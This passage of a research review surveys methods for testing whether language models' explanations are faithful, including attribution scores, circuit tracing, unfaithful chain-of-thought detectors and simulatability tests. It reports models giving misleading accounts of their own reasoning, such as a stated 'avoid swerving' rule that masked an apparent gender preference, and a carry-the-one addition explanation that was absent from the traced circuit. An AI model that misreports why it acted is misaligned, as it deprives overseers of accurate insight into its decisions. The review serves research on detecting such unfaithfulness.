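Attribution methods score each part of a single input, such as a loan application, by how the model's output changes when that part is erased. Unlike an average effect across a thousand applications, these scores can help show what decided one applicant's case. A researcher can then check whether the factor the model cites also has a high score. But there are several reasonable ways to calculate the scores, and they can rank different factors highest.

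### Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values

Occlusion removes one feature and measures the change. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, write the score of a word w as:

a(w) = f(x) − f(x without w)

Here x is the input and f is the model's output, such as the probability that a film review is positive.

LIME makes many copies of a text, removes a random set of words from each, and runs the model on them. It then fits a weighted sum to the outputs, with one weight for each word. Copies with fewer words missing count more in the fit, so the weights describe how the model behaves near the original text. Choice experiments estimate the same kind of weight, but across many choices rather than for a single input.

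Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

Here n is the number of features, S ranges over every set of features that excludes feature i, |S| is the number of features in the set, and f(S) is the output when the model is given only those features. Equivalently, if all the features are erased and then restored one at a time, the Shapley value of a feature is the average change in the output when that feature is restored, taken over all possible orders. The values add up to the difference between the output for the full input and the output with everything erased.

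Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every possible set of features, and 20 features have over a million sets. SHAP, the best-known method based on Shapley values, therefore estimates them from a sample of those sets.

### When either of two features is enough

A hypothetical model gives a loan application 6 points if the applicant has a steady job, large savings, or both. One applicant has both, so she scores 6.

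If the job is removed, her savings keep the score at 6, and the reverse is also true. Occlusion therefore gives each feature a score of 0, although removing both would cost her all 6 points. For the Shapley values there are only two orders to consider. The job adds 6 points if it returns first and nothing if it returns second, so its value is ½ × 6 + ½ × 0 = 3. Savings also get 3. LIME falls in between, at a level that depends on how strongly it favours lightly edited copies. If each missing feature halves a copy's weight, the job and the savings get 2 each. (This ignores the penalty that LIME uses to push small weights to zero.)

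Now suppose that fluent English always adds another 2 points, whatever else the application contains.

| Feature | Occlusion | LIME | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Large savings | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Fluent English | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the model says the job was its main reason, occlusion makes the explanation look false, because it gives the job no influence and makes English the main driver. Shapley values make the explanation look true but incomplete, because the job is one of two equal main drivers. LIME gives all three features equal weight.

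More data would not settle this, because the scores measure different things. Occlusion measures influence, which an applicant needs to know if she is thinking of leaving her job before applying, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the model rewards employment.

Occlusion and Shapley values are identical when the effects of the features add up, and both give zero to a feature that never changes the output, whatever else is present. Evidence that a stated reason played no part can therefore be fairly secure, as long as researchers have tested the feature in different combinations. A finding that an explanation ranked its factors wrongly is less secure when the factors overlap, because the two methods can rank them differently. Freedman and Toni use a surrogate in which contributions add, which removes this ambiguity from their main-driver calculation but doesn't show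 that contributions added in the models' own choices.

### How many features and combinations matter

How much these definitions can disagree depends on how often features act in combination. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, studied this by replacing random words or sentences with a placeholder. For film reviews, they recorded the model's score for "positive". For question answering, they recorded how likely the model was to produce its original answer. They then wrote the output as a sum of terms, one for each possible combination of features:

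f(m) = Σ_k (−1)^⟨m,k⟩ F(k)

Here m specifies which features remain, k specifies a combination of features, and ⟨m,k⟩ is the number of features in that combination that remain. Each term adds F(k) if that number is even and subtracts it if the number is odd. A model's output is sparse if nearly all F(k) values are close to zero.

In the two-feature loan example, the model's score is exactly the sum of a constant, 4.5, and three terms, each of size 1.5, for the job, savings and the pair. A weighted sum leaves out the term for the pair, and its R², the share of variation across the masked copies that it reproduces, is 0.67. A weighted sum can therefore look fairly accurate without showing that either feature would have been enough.

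Kang and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean R², which measures how well a surrogate predicts the model's outputs for masked text. They tested a small classifier on the reviews and Llama 3.2 3B on the questions. The table gives averages for some of the lengths they tried.

| Input | Terms found | R² with combinations (SPEX) | R² of a weighted sum (LIME) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
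| Film reviews, 256–511 words | 100 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Counting and arithmetic questions, 128–255 words | 59 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Counting and arithmetic questions, 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Questions about several articles, 8–15 sentences | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Questions about several articles, 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

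The 82 terms for the longest reviews are a tiny fraction of the more than 10³⁰⁰ possible combinations, but still far more than anyone would put in an explanation. Short reviews needed 370 terms on average, many times the number of words they contained. These counts don't show how many of the terms were large. The lower count for longer reviews also doesn't show that fewer things matter in longer texts, because SPEX reproduced less of the output for them and may have missed many small terms.

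For the film reviews, these results support "many factors" better than "a few factors in combination". A weighted sum of single words accounted for most of the fit, and combinations raised R² by 0.12 to 0.25, depending on length. Combinations mattered much more in short sets of articles, where they raised R² from 0.38 to 0.87. This makes sense because those questions require facts from more than one sentence. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way combination was exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. A good explanation would cite all three together, because citing only one would be incomplete.

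Some combinations of words also work well as a single reason. In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores, though neither word is positive on its own. The phrase "never fails" is a better explanation than either word.

Kang and colleagues found a less obvious combination in a variant of the trolley problem, the puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley. In their version, the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini still gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two mentions of "trolley". SPEX found a negative effect from the combination of both mentions with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests the model was answering the famous version of the puzzle. "It resembled the usual trolley problem" would be a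 good one-reason explanation of the mistake, although no single word in the prompt corresponds to it. The prompt demanded a one-word answer, so the experiment doesn't show what reason the model would have given.

Llama 3.2 3B also did poorly on the puzzle, answering correctly only 11.8% of the time. For this model, SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, which warns that pulling the lever may cause physical strain. These scores are surprising because the warning is another reason not to pull the lever. But a direct check supports them, since deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%.

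### Cheaper searches and damaged text

At the setting used for these figures, SPEX needs about 16,000 to 43,000 masked copies of each input, too many to be practical for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. It trains a set of small decision trees to imitate the language model's outputs, then extracts the important combinations from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set for reviews of 256 to 512 words.

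The trees work well because the combinations tend to be nested. When Butler and colleagues dropped one member at a time from each of the strongest combinations in a sample of film reviews and captioned images, more than 80% of the resulting smaller combinations were also among the strongest. The mathematics produces some of this nesting automatically, so it is only limited evidence for what would favor one-reason explanations, that a word that matters in a group usually matters by itself too. If the loan model had required both a job and savings, the terms for the job, the savings and the pair would again all have had a size of 1.5, even though the job would have had no effect without savings.

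The R² values also mainly reflect how a model handles badly damaged reviews, because random masking removes half the words on average. Huang and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes refused to classify sentences with missing words until they told it to do its best. A feature's importance in fragments may differ from its importance in the complete text that the model is supposed to explain.

Shapley values score very badly on this measure. For the longest film reviews, SHAP's R² was −17.3. A negative R² means the predictions are worse than always guessing the average. Kang and colleagues point out that Shapley values are designed to divide up the output for the full text, not to predict the outputs for masked copies. A method can therefore fail this kind of test and still do what it was designed to do.

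### Self-explanations beside attribution scores

In 2023, Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to classify 100 sentences from film reviews and to score the importance of every word. They compared its scores with those from occlusion and LIME. In one test, they removed the words each method ranked highest and measured how far the model's stated confidence fell. When ChatGPT explained its answer afterwards, the average drop was 0.27 for both its own scores and LIME, and 0.20 for occlusion. Across five tests, no method was clearly best.

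But the methods gave very different results for which words mattered. LIME's results also differed from occlusion's, so a self-explanation that differs from one of them isn't necessarily wrong. LIME's scores were probably noisy, because the researchers used about 183 edited copies of each sentence instead of the software's default of 5,000.

The tests may also have been too weak to separate good explanations from bad ones. Removing the word a method ranked highest changed the classification in only 7% to 18% of cases, perhaps because several words in a review often support the same classification. ChatGPT's own scores were also coarse. Sentences averaged 18.2 words, but the scores took only 2.7 different values per sentence when it explained before classifying and 5.7 when it explained after. Many words therefore tied, which often leaves no clear main driver to compare.

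Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared newer models' explanations by whether they help GPT-5-mini predict the model's answer to another question. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in each pair about the same passage. An attribution method selected the most influential sentence or word in the passage, and a fixed template turned it into an explanation. The table gives the range of gains across the three models over predictions made without an explanation.

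| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and words, quoted | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Model's explanation after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Most influential word, quoted | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The attribution method scored higher than the explanations the models gave after answering, but the format may explain much of the difference. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote the attribution results as one fluent sentence, the gain fell to between 1.7 and 2.4 points, even though the selected evidence was the same. A low score for a short paraphrase therefore doesn't show that it contains the wrong factor.

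The most influential sentence alone produced an average gain of 13.8 points, which was most of the 16.9-point gain from the top three sentences together.

It is less clear how much of these gains comes from information about the particular model. Llama's chains of thought improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2. About three quarters of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage that applies to any model. The researchers also chose the second question at random from the same passage, so the reason for the first answer may have little to do with the second question.

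### Changing the weights that a model reports

Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, use the model's own list of factors as the starting point. LAMP asks a model to classify a text, report a probability and list the factors behind its answer with a weight for each. The researchers condense repeated lists into five factors. They then change the weights slightly at random, give the model the same text and factors with the new weights, and ask for a new probability. After many repetitions, they fit a weighted sum:

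p = β₁w₁ + β₂w₂ + … + β₅w₅ + ε

Here p is the probability the model outputs, each w is the weight given to a factor, each β measures how strongly that weight affects the probability, and ε is the error. If the model's explanation lists a factor as important but changing that factor's weight doesn't change p, the explanation is inconsistent with the answer.

Across four models and three tasks, the fitted sums had an R² between 0.16 and 0.42, so the stated weights accounted for less than half of the variation in the reported probabilities. Chen and colleagues found better fits when the model was less certain. They attribute the modest R² values partly to probabilities barely moving near 0 or 1. Randomness in the model's answers could also lower R².

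LAMP tests only whether the probability responds to the listed factors. Suppose a model favours female applicants but lists only skills, experience and stamina. The application stays the same while the weights change, so the applicant's gender contributes the same amount every time. The regression therefore cannot identify gender's effect, and the fit could be perfect even if gender was the main driver. Chen and colleagues say they do not aim to validate whether the factors are causally correct.

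Even for the listed factors, the evidence is indirect, because the new weights appear in the prompt. If the prompt says that a favourable factor now counts for less, a model could lower its probability because that is the sensible response, regardless of what produced its original answer.

Chen and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which a model rewrote each text to reflect altered weights. In one film review, for example, "thoroughly uninteresting" became "somewhat engaging". The fitted sum predicted the new probabilities with a fairly small error, and did better than a baseline that always gave the average prediction. This is stronger evidence, but the fitted sum still needed the weights that the model reported for the new text. A more favourable tone could raise both those weights and the probability without one explaining the other.

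On gastroenterology cases, GPT-4.1-mini's fitted effects agreed with doctors' expectations at a rate of 0.697, while the doctors agreed with one another at 0.635. This agreement makes the factors plausible, but not necessarily faithful to how the model reached its answers.

### An addition that the model described wrongly

All of these methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers replaced part of the network with a trained substitute that has 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They then used a method called circuit tracing to draw an attribution graph for a given prompt, which shows how strongly the active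 features contribute to one another and to the next word. To test the graph, they suppressed some of the features in the original model and checked whether its output changed as they expected from the graph.

When the model added 36 and 59, the graph showed two parallel routes. One estimated the size of the answer by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other found the last digit, using a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

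That explanation is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 with the 9. But the graph contains no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add.

Editing the numbers could not have exposed this mismatch. The schoolbook method and the parallel routes both give the correct sum, so changing a digit changes both answers in the same way. Occlusion and Shapley values would give the digits the same scores in either case. These methods can test whether a model named the right parts of the input, but checking its explanation of how it combined them requires evidence from inside the network.

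### One diagnosis behind several symptoms

A medical example from the same study is more favourable to one-reason explanations. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain, a headache, nausea and raised liver enzymes. When asked which other symptom to check for, the model named visual disturbances. It explained that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

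The prompt never used the word "preeclampsia", but features for that condition were active inside the model. Pregnancy contributed most to them, followed by blood pressure and then the other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem. "Preeclampsia" was therefore a real step toward the answer, and it summarized several unequal factors well without showing which symptoms had mattered most.

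In another case, a man had shortness of breath and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. It explained that chest pain could point to an acute heart problem and make the case more urgent. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, did contribute to the answer. But they received only weak input from any of the listed symptoms, and Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell from the graph whether urgency had influenced the choice.

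### How far a trace can be trusted

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are the successes. The replacement features don't fully reproduce the original network, so each graph includes "error nodes" for the part that nobody can interpret. The graphs also don't explain the network's attention patterns, which determine where information moves between words. The researchers remove weak connections and group similar features by hand.

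Later work has the same limits. *ADAG* (2026) describes interpreting circuits as ad hoc and heavily reliant on researchers' own analysis. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides up the network differently but notes that its attribution graphs are still incomplete explanations, because nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

Because of these gaps, a trace is better evidence that something contributed to an answer than that it didn't. Researchers can suppress a feature and see the answer change, as they did for preeclampsia, but they can't test a carrying step they never found. The evidence against the model's explanation of how it added is still fairly strong, since the two routes are enough to produce 95, but a weak carrying process could be missing from the graph.

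### Comparing traces with written reasoning

Traces can also suggest that written reasoning had little effect on an answer. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) describes a maths problem where the model preferred a wrong answer and the reasoning in the prompt contributed very little to that preference. Most of it came from internal biases, especially the marker that opens the text. The paper concludes that the model didn't misread the logical steps. But the same marker opens other prompts too, so it can't by itself explain why the model preferred this wrong answer.

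Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) turned the comparison into an automatic test in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*. Tracing a whole chain of thought takes a lot of computation, so they trace only a few informative words in each sentence. They represent the chain twice, once using the traced circuits and once using the network's internal state as it processes each sentence. They treat a large distance between the two as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

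The method correctly classified 69% of Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning chains on logic questions and 77% or 78% on three other sets. A language model that judged the written reasoning got between 53% and 74% right, so information from inside the network seems to help.

However, people assigned the correct labels by applying criteria for unfaithful reasoning, such as whether a chain justified an answer that the model had already settled on. They had no direct record of what drove each answer, so the test partly measures how well the method reproduces their judgements. Shen and colleagues also trained the method on such labels, and it performed much worse when they trained it on other subjects and tested it on maths. The method gives a single score for the whole chain, which an overseer can use to flag reasoning that may be unfaithful but not to identify a factor that the model left out.

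## Whether an explanation helps predict the model's other answers

People often want an explanation to help them predict a model's other answers. If a model diagnoses heart disease and cites the patient's age, a doctor will expect a different answer for a much younger patient with the same symptoms. Researchers can check that expectation by describing the younger patient to the model, without knowing how it works internally. The explanation can pass this test even if it omits another factor that influenced the diagnosis, such as cholesterol, because it only has to help an observer predict the model's answers to similar inputs.

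### Measuring the gain

Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's answers. Observers often do well without any explanation, because many small changes leave the answer alone. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore has another language model, the predictor, make two predictions. For the first, the predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question. For the second, it also sees the explanation. The normalised simulatability gain, or NSG, compares the two:

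NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

The denominator is the share of predictions that were wrong without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.78, the NSG is 0.08/0.30, or about 0.27, so the explanation removed 27% of the errors. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative score means the explanation made predictions worse. The score is a net figure, since an explanation can correct some predictions and make others wrong.

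The researchers tested 18 models on seven datasets. Six contained short descriptions of people, and the models had to predict, for example, whether a patient had diabetes, whether an employee would soon quit, or whether someone earned more than $50,000. The seventh contained dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of questions. In the first six, the two descriptions in a pair differed in at most two features. Both descriptions came from the dataset, which avoids the implausible combinations that editing can create, such as an executive on an entry-level salary. Five predictor models then predicted the tested models' answers, and the table gives their average accuracy for some of the 18 models.

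| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

The first two rows are the lowest and highest scores, so explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors. Larger models tended to score higher within the Qwen 3 family, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models, and extra reasoning time helped little.

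The task mattered more, with an average NSG of 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the traffic dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B's explanations of its choices in the dilemmas made predictions worse (an NSG of −30.4%). In a separate test on questions about social stereotypes, like those in *Walk the Talk?*, Qwen3-32B scored 9.4% and Gemma 3 27B 2.9%.

Some prediction errors are unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. The researchers estimated that a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with actual scores of about 35% for both. The estimate doesn't separate out answers that flip because of trivial changes in wording. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that tests based on similar inputs rarely measure this sensitivity separately. When an answer flips this easily,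 failing to predict the flip counts against the explanation.

### Where the gain comes from

Without explanations, the predictors expected too many changes in the model's answers. When the model had kept its answer, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the predictor. With explanations, that fell to 12% to 20%. A one-reason explanation could help in the same way. If a model cites only an employee's short tenure, the predictor can infer that her marital status won't matter. This inference helps as long as the omitted factors really are minor.

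Most of the gain may come from learning what doesn't affect the model's answers. If the models kept their answers in three quarters of the pairs, fewer false predictions of change would explain the whole improvement for four of the five predictors, and those four would have become slightly worse at spotting real changes. If the models kept their answers in only half of the pairs, explanations would have helped both to avoid false predictions of change and to spot real changes.

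Explanations also helped the better predictors less. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were right 78% to 79% of the time without explanations, and explanations removed just under a quarter of their errors. The other three started at 65% to 68%, and explanations removed about a third of their errors.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much by replacing each model's explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced an average NSG of 30.2% to 35.9%, depending on the family, while the substitutes produced 28.0% to 33.2%. The advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points was statistically reliable for all five families, and the paper attributes it to privileged self-knowledge. But the substitutes still provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so the predictors mostly learned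 how a capable model would judge such a case and only a little about the particular model that had answered.

That small part can still decide whether a prediction is right. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman with a low salary and an entry-level job would soon quit. GPT-5.2 called her short tenure the strongest risk, while Sonnet emphasised that her pay and position were low for her age and degree. The researchers then presented an otherwise identical employee with a longer tenure and a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would quit. All five predictors got both models' answers right when they read each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when they read the other model's.

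### Explanations that misled every predictor

After reading the explanation, all five predictors were wrong in about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model (15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls these explanations highly misleading, but its definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right beforehand, so some of these predictions would have been wrong without the explanation too.

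GPT-5.2 gave one such explanation in a traffic dilemma. If the car continued, it would hit a concrete barrier and kill its four occupants: two male doctors, a male executive and another man. If it swerved, it would kill four pedestrians crossing on a red signal: two female doctors, a female executive and another woman. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that keeping the current course is generally preferable to swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 cited a similar principle and made the same switch.

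Both models let the men die in both versions. A preference for sparing women would explain all four choices, whereas a rule against swerving explains only two. The rule may have had some influence that gender outweighed, in which case the explanations ranked the factors wrongly, or it may have played no part. To find out, researchers would need to make the two groups alike and check whether the models preferred not to swerve. They would also need several responses to each version, because the study collected only one from each model.

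The researchers also looked for the features that most often accompany misleading explanations. For each feature, they calculated a relative risk:

relative risk = (misleading rate when the feature changes) / (misleading rate when it stays the same)

In the income task, the relative risk was about 1.3 for occupation and about 1.0 for race, sex and age. For education, the paper gives about 1.4 in its text and 1.60 in a figure. In the breast cancer task, the relative risk was 1.83 for radiation therapy but close to 1 for the degree of malignancy, which influenced the answers most. The paper concludes that misleading explanations come mainly from difficulty in describing how the models use features relevant to the task, and less from hiding social bias.

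A relative risk of 1.0 for race is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it means that changing race led to misleading explanations about as often as changing other features did. Every pair differs in some feature, so pairs with the same race must differ in education, occupation or something else.

In one misleading case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white female executive who had never married earned more than $50,000, and called her occupation the dominant factor. Its explanation discussed the gender pay gap and her vocational degree but never mentioned race or marital status. When the researchers described a black, divorced woman with the same job and education, Sonnet predicted that she earned less. Race and marital status both changed, so we can't tell from this pair which of them mattered.

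### Asking models what would change their answers

An observer can ask the model directly what would change its answer instead of inferring this from an explanation. In an example from *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), a model judges a résumé and must then edit the résumé so that the model would make the opposite recommendation. The researchers show the edited résumé to the model in a separate session. The edit serves as the explanation, and it passes if the recommendation changes.

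Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, also measured whether such edits were larger than necessary. They built three tasks with 1,600 to 1,936 possible inputs each, few enough to record a model's answer to every one and find the smallest change that would reverse it. Models had to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 based on age and education, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million based on its size and layout, and whether a patient had heart disease based on four details.

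The size of an edit is the change in each feature divided by that feature's full range, averaged over all the features. Moving only one of four features from its lowest value to its highest is therefore an edit of size 0.25. An edit is valid if it reverses the model's answer, and its overshoot is how much larger it is than the smallest valid edit. The table shows averages over seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

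| Task | Any edit: valid | Any edit: overshoot | Smallest edit: valid | Smallest edit: overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

When the models could make any edit, they usually made one far larger than necessary. To turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the maximum value for every feature in 46% of cases. That edit works, but it doesn't show which feature had kept the price down. When the prompt asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models usually changed too little for the edit to work. The edits that did work were only slightly larger than necessary. The models found the smallest valid edit 14.9% of the time with this prompt and 2.9% without it.

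Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple causes of the failed edits. Llama 3.3 70B's answers in the income task were stable enough that 91.4% of its failed edits also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. o3 always correctly picked which of four houses was closest to a given one, so it understood the measure of distance. DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict its own answer to the edited question in 30 samples of its reasoning on the house task. Telling it to do so raised the share of valid edits only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

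A model can fail in this way and still be right about the main driver of its answer. Suppose a model would change its diagnosis if a patient's blood pressure fell from 135 to 120, but it proposes lowering it only to 125. The edit fails, even though the model picked a feature that matters and changed it in the right direction. Finding the value at which an answer changes is harder than identifying the most important factor, and a one-reason explanation requires only the second.

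Larger models did much better in a September 2026 study of ordinary text. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models to edit film reviews and short passages just enough to reverse their own classifications. With the basic prompt, the success rate on the reviews rose from 3% for the smallest Llama model to 82% for the largest, and from 17% to 94% for Qwen. Across all the tests, each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points.

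The edits were probably larger than necessary. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model made edits amounting to about 22% of the reviews' length. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" throughout a review pushes it well past the point where the classification changes. Kalyvas and colleagues couldn't search all possible reviews for the smallest edit that would work, so they could measure only how close each edited text was to the original. The high success rates therefore don't contradict the results on houses and patients.

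Another version of the prompt comes closer to testing stated reasons. The model first listed the words it said had caused its classification, then tried to reverse the classification by changing only those words. Changing them reversed it on 89% of reviews for the largest Llama model and 83% for the largest Qwen model. This doesn't show that those words drove the original answer more than others did.

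Averaged over the 20 combinations of model and task, this prompt succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 62% for the basic prompt, although Kalyvas and colleagues say it makes explanations less faithful. It did worse than the basic prompt on both tasks for the three largest Qwen models. The most successful version, which kept the original classification in the conversation, worked 65% of the time.

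### Why the comparison cases matter

The same explanation can pass or fail depending on which cases researchers use to test it. Suppose GPT-5.2 always spares the women in the traffic dilemma but explains that it avoids swerving. If the men are always in the car's path and the researchers change only people's jobs, the explanation will predict every choice correctly. If the women are in the car's path in half of the cases, the explanation will be wrong in those cases.

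Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, prove a general version of this result. They study sufficiency, meaning whether an explanation contains enough information to account for the output. An older test applies to explanations that consist of selected words from the input. As *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes it, researchers delete everything else and measure the drop in the model's score for its original answer:

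drop = s(x) − s(selected words only)

Here s is the score and x is the full input. A small drop means that the selected words were nearly sufficient. But a sentence such as "I avoid swerving" doesn't select any words to keep. Nguyen and colleagues instead consider all the other inputs that could have received the same explanation. The explanation is sufficient if:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x′) × p(x′ | e)

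The left side is the probability of answer y to the original input. The right side is the average probability of y over every input x′ that fits explanation e, weighted by how likely each input is. According to the theorem, if the answer varies among inputs with the same explanation, the explanation can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another. Researchers therefore have to specify the distribution before they can say whether an explanation is sufficient.

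Nguyen and colleagues have a model answer a question, explain its answer, and then write other inputs that would fit the explanation. They compare the model's answers to those inputs with its answers to the original question. Explanations were generally insufficient by this test, and the scores had little relation to the models' size or accuracy.

This test is much harder for a short explanation to pass than the NSG test, because the new inputs have to match only the explanation, so anything it left out can change. In the NSG test, the predictor sees the whole original input and the model's answer, and in most of the datasets the new input differs from the original in at most two features, so an insufficient explanation can still improve predictions. For Qwen3-32B, the NSG fell when the researchers allowed pairs to differ in more features.

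In the invented drug example from the start of this report, the model chose drug A with probability 0.88 and gave "Efficacy" as its reason. That reason was true but incomplete, because efficacy was the largest factor but not the only one. An observer might conclude from it that only a change in efficacy would reverse the choice.

| Change to the drugs | Observer predicts | Chance of being right |
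|---|---|---|
| Their durability becomes equal | A | 93% |
| Their safety becomes equal | A | 73% |
| B becomes two levels more effective than A | B | 60% |
| B becomes one level safer than A | A | 50% |
| B becomes one level better on both safety and adherence | A | 31% |

The observer predicts the model's answers well when a minor factor changes and badly when several omitted factors change together. The observer's average score therefore depends heavily on how many cases of each kind the researchers include.

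### What a gain shows about a single reason

The prompts in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* asked for a detailed assessment and a list of as many important factors as were relevant, so the paper didn't test one-reason explanations. In one example, a model predicted that an employee would stay and listed five factors, including her low salary, junior position and youth. Its assessment treated those three as reasons she might leave. The list alone wouldn't have shown a reader whether each factor counted toward her staying or leaving.

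Longer explanations aren't always more useful. For the Qwen 3 models, explanations averaging 135 words helped predictors more than chains of thought averaging 722 words. Hong and Roth found the opposite for explanations written after the answer, but they used different tasks and prompts.

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested the individual factors that models cite. Eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models recommended one of 13 financial advisers to each of 100 invented clients, each described by 18 details, then ranked the three details they said had most influenced the choice. A detail's necessity score is how often the recommendation changed when the researchers replaced that detail with a very different value. Its sufficiency score is how often the recommendation stayed the same when they kept that detail and marked the other 17 as unknown.

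The first detail that models cited had an average necessity score of 0.73, the second 0.58 and the third 0.48. The strongest detail that they didn't cite averaged 0.70. In 57.6% of responses, at least one uncited detail scored higher than the weakest of the three cited ones. This is still far better than guessing, because if three details were chosen at random and there were no ties, it would happen more than 99% of the time. Noise also makes the models look worse, because the strongest uncited detail is the highest of 15 scores, each based on only three trials.

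The first detail cited therefore usually mattered, but other details often mattered as much. The average sufficiency score was below 0.49 for each of the three cited positions, so one cited detail by itself usually wasn't enough to reproduce the recommendation. Picking at random from the 13 advisers, though, would reproduce it only about 8% of the time.

In a second task, the models rated how risky a prompt was on a five-point scale and cited the types of risk that had influenced the rating. An uncited type scored higher than the weakest cited one less often, in 25.8% of responses for necessity and 8.9% for sufficiency. Each prompt contained only three or four types of risk, so the models had little opportunity to omit one. Larger edits again had more effect. Replacing the passage behind the first citation with a different type of risk changed the rating 71% of the time, while rewording it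 as another example of the same type changed the rating 31% of the time. Rewording the passages behind the second and third citations changed the rating about as often. Some of a cited factor's apparent influence can therefore come from the model's sensitivity to wording.

More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which client details to cite. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 left out a detail with a higher sufficiency score than the weakest one it cited in 76% of its responses. At the highest reasoning setting, this fell to 40%. The order of the cited details didn't improve as steadily. A model can therefore get better at including the important factors without getting equally better at naming the most important one, which a one-reason explanation requires.

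An explanation can have a positive NSG even if the factor it cites had no influence. If the people in the car's path were usually men, for example, the rule against swerving would predict many choices correctly even without influencing them. A correct prediction also doesn't show which feature mattered when two change together. GPT-5.2 may have changed its answer about the saleswoman because of her longer tenure, as its explanation implied, or because of her postgraduate degree. Changing her tenure alone would test the stated reason.

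## Asking and training models to report many factors

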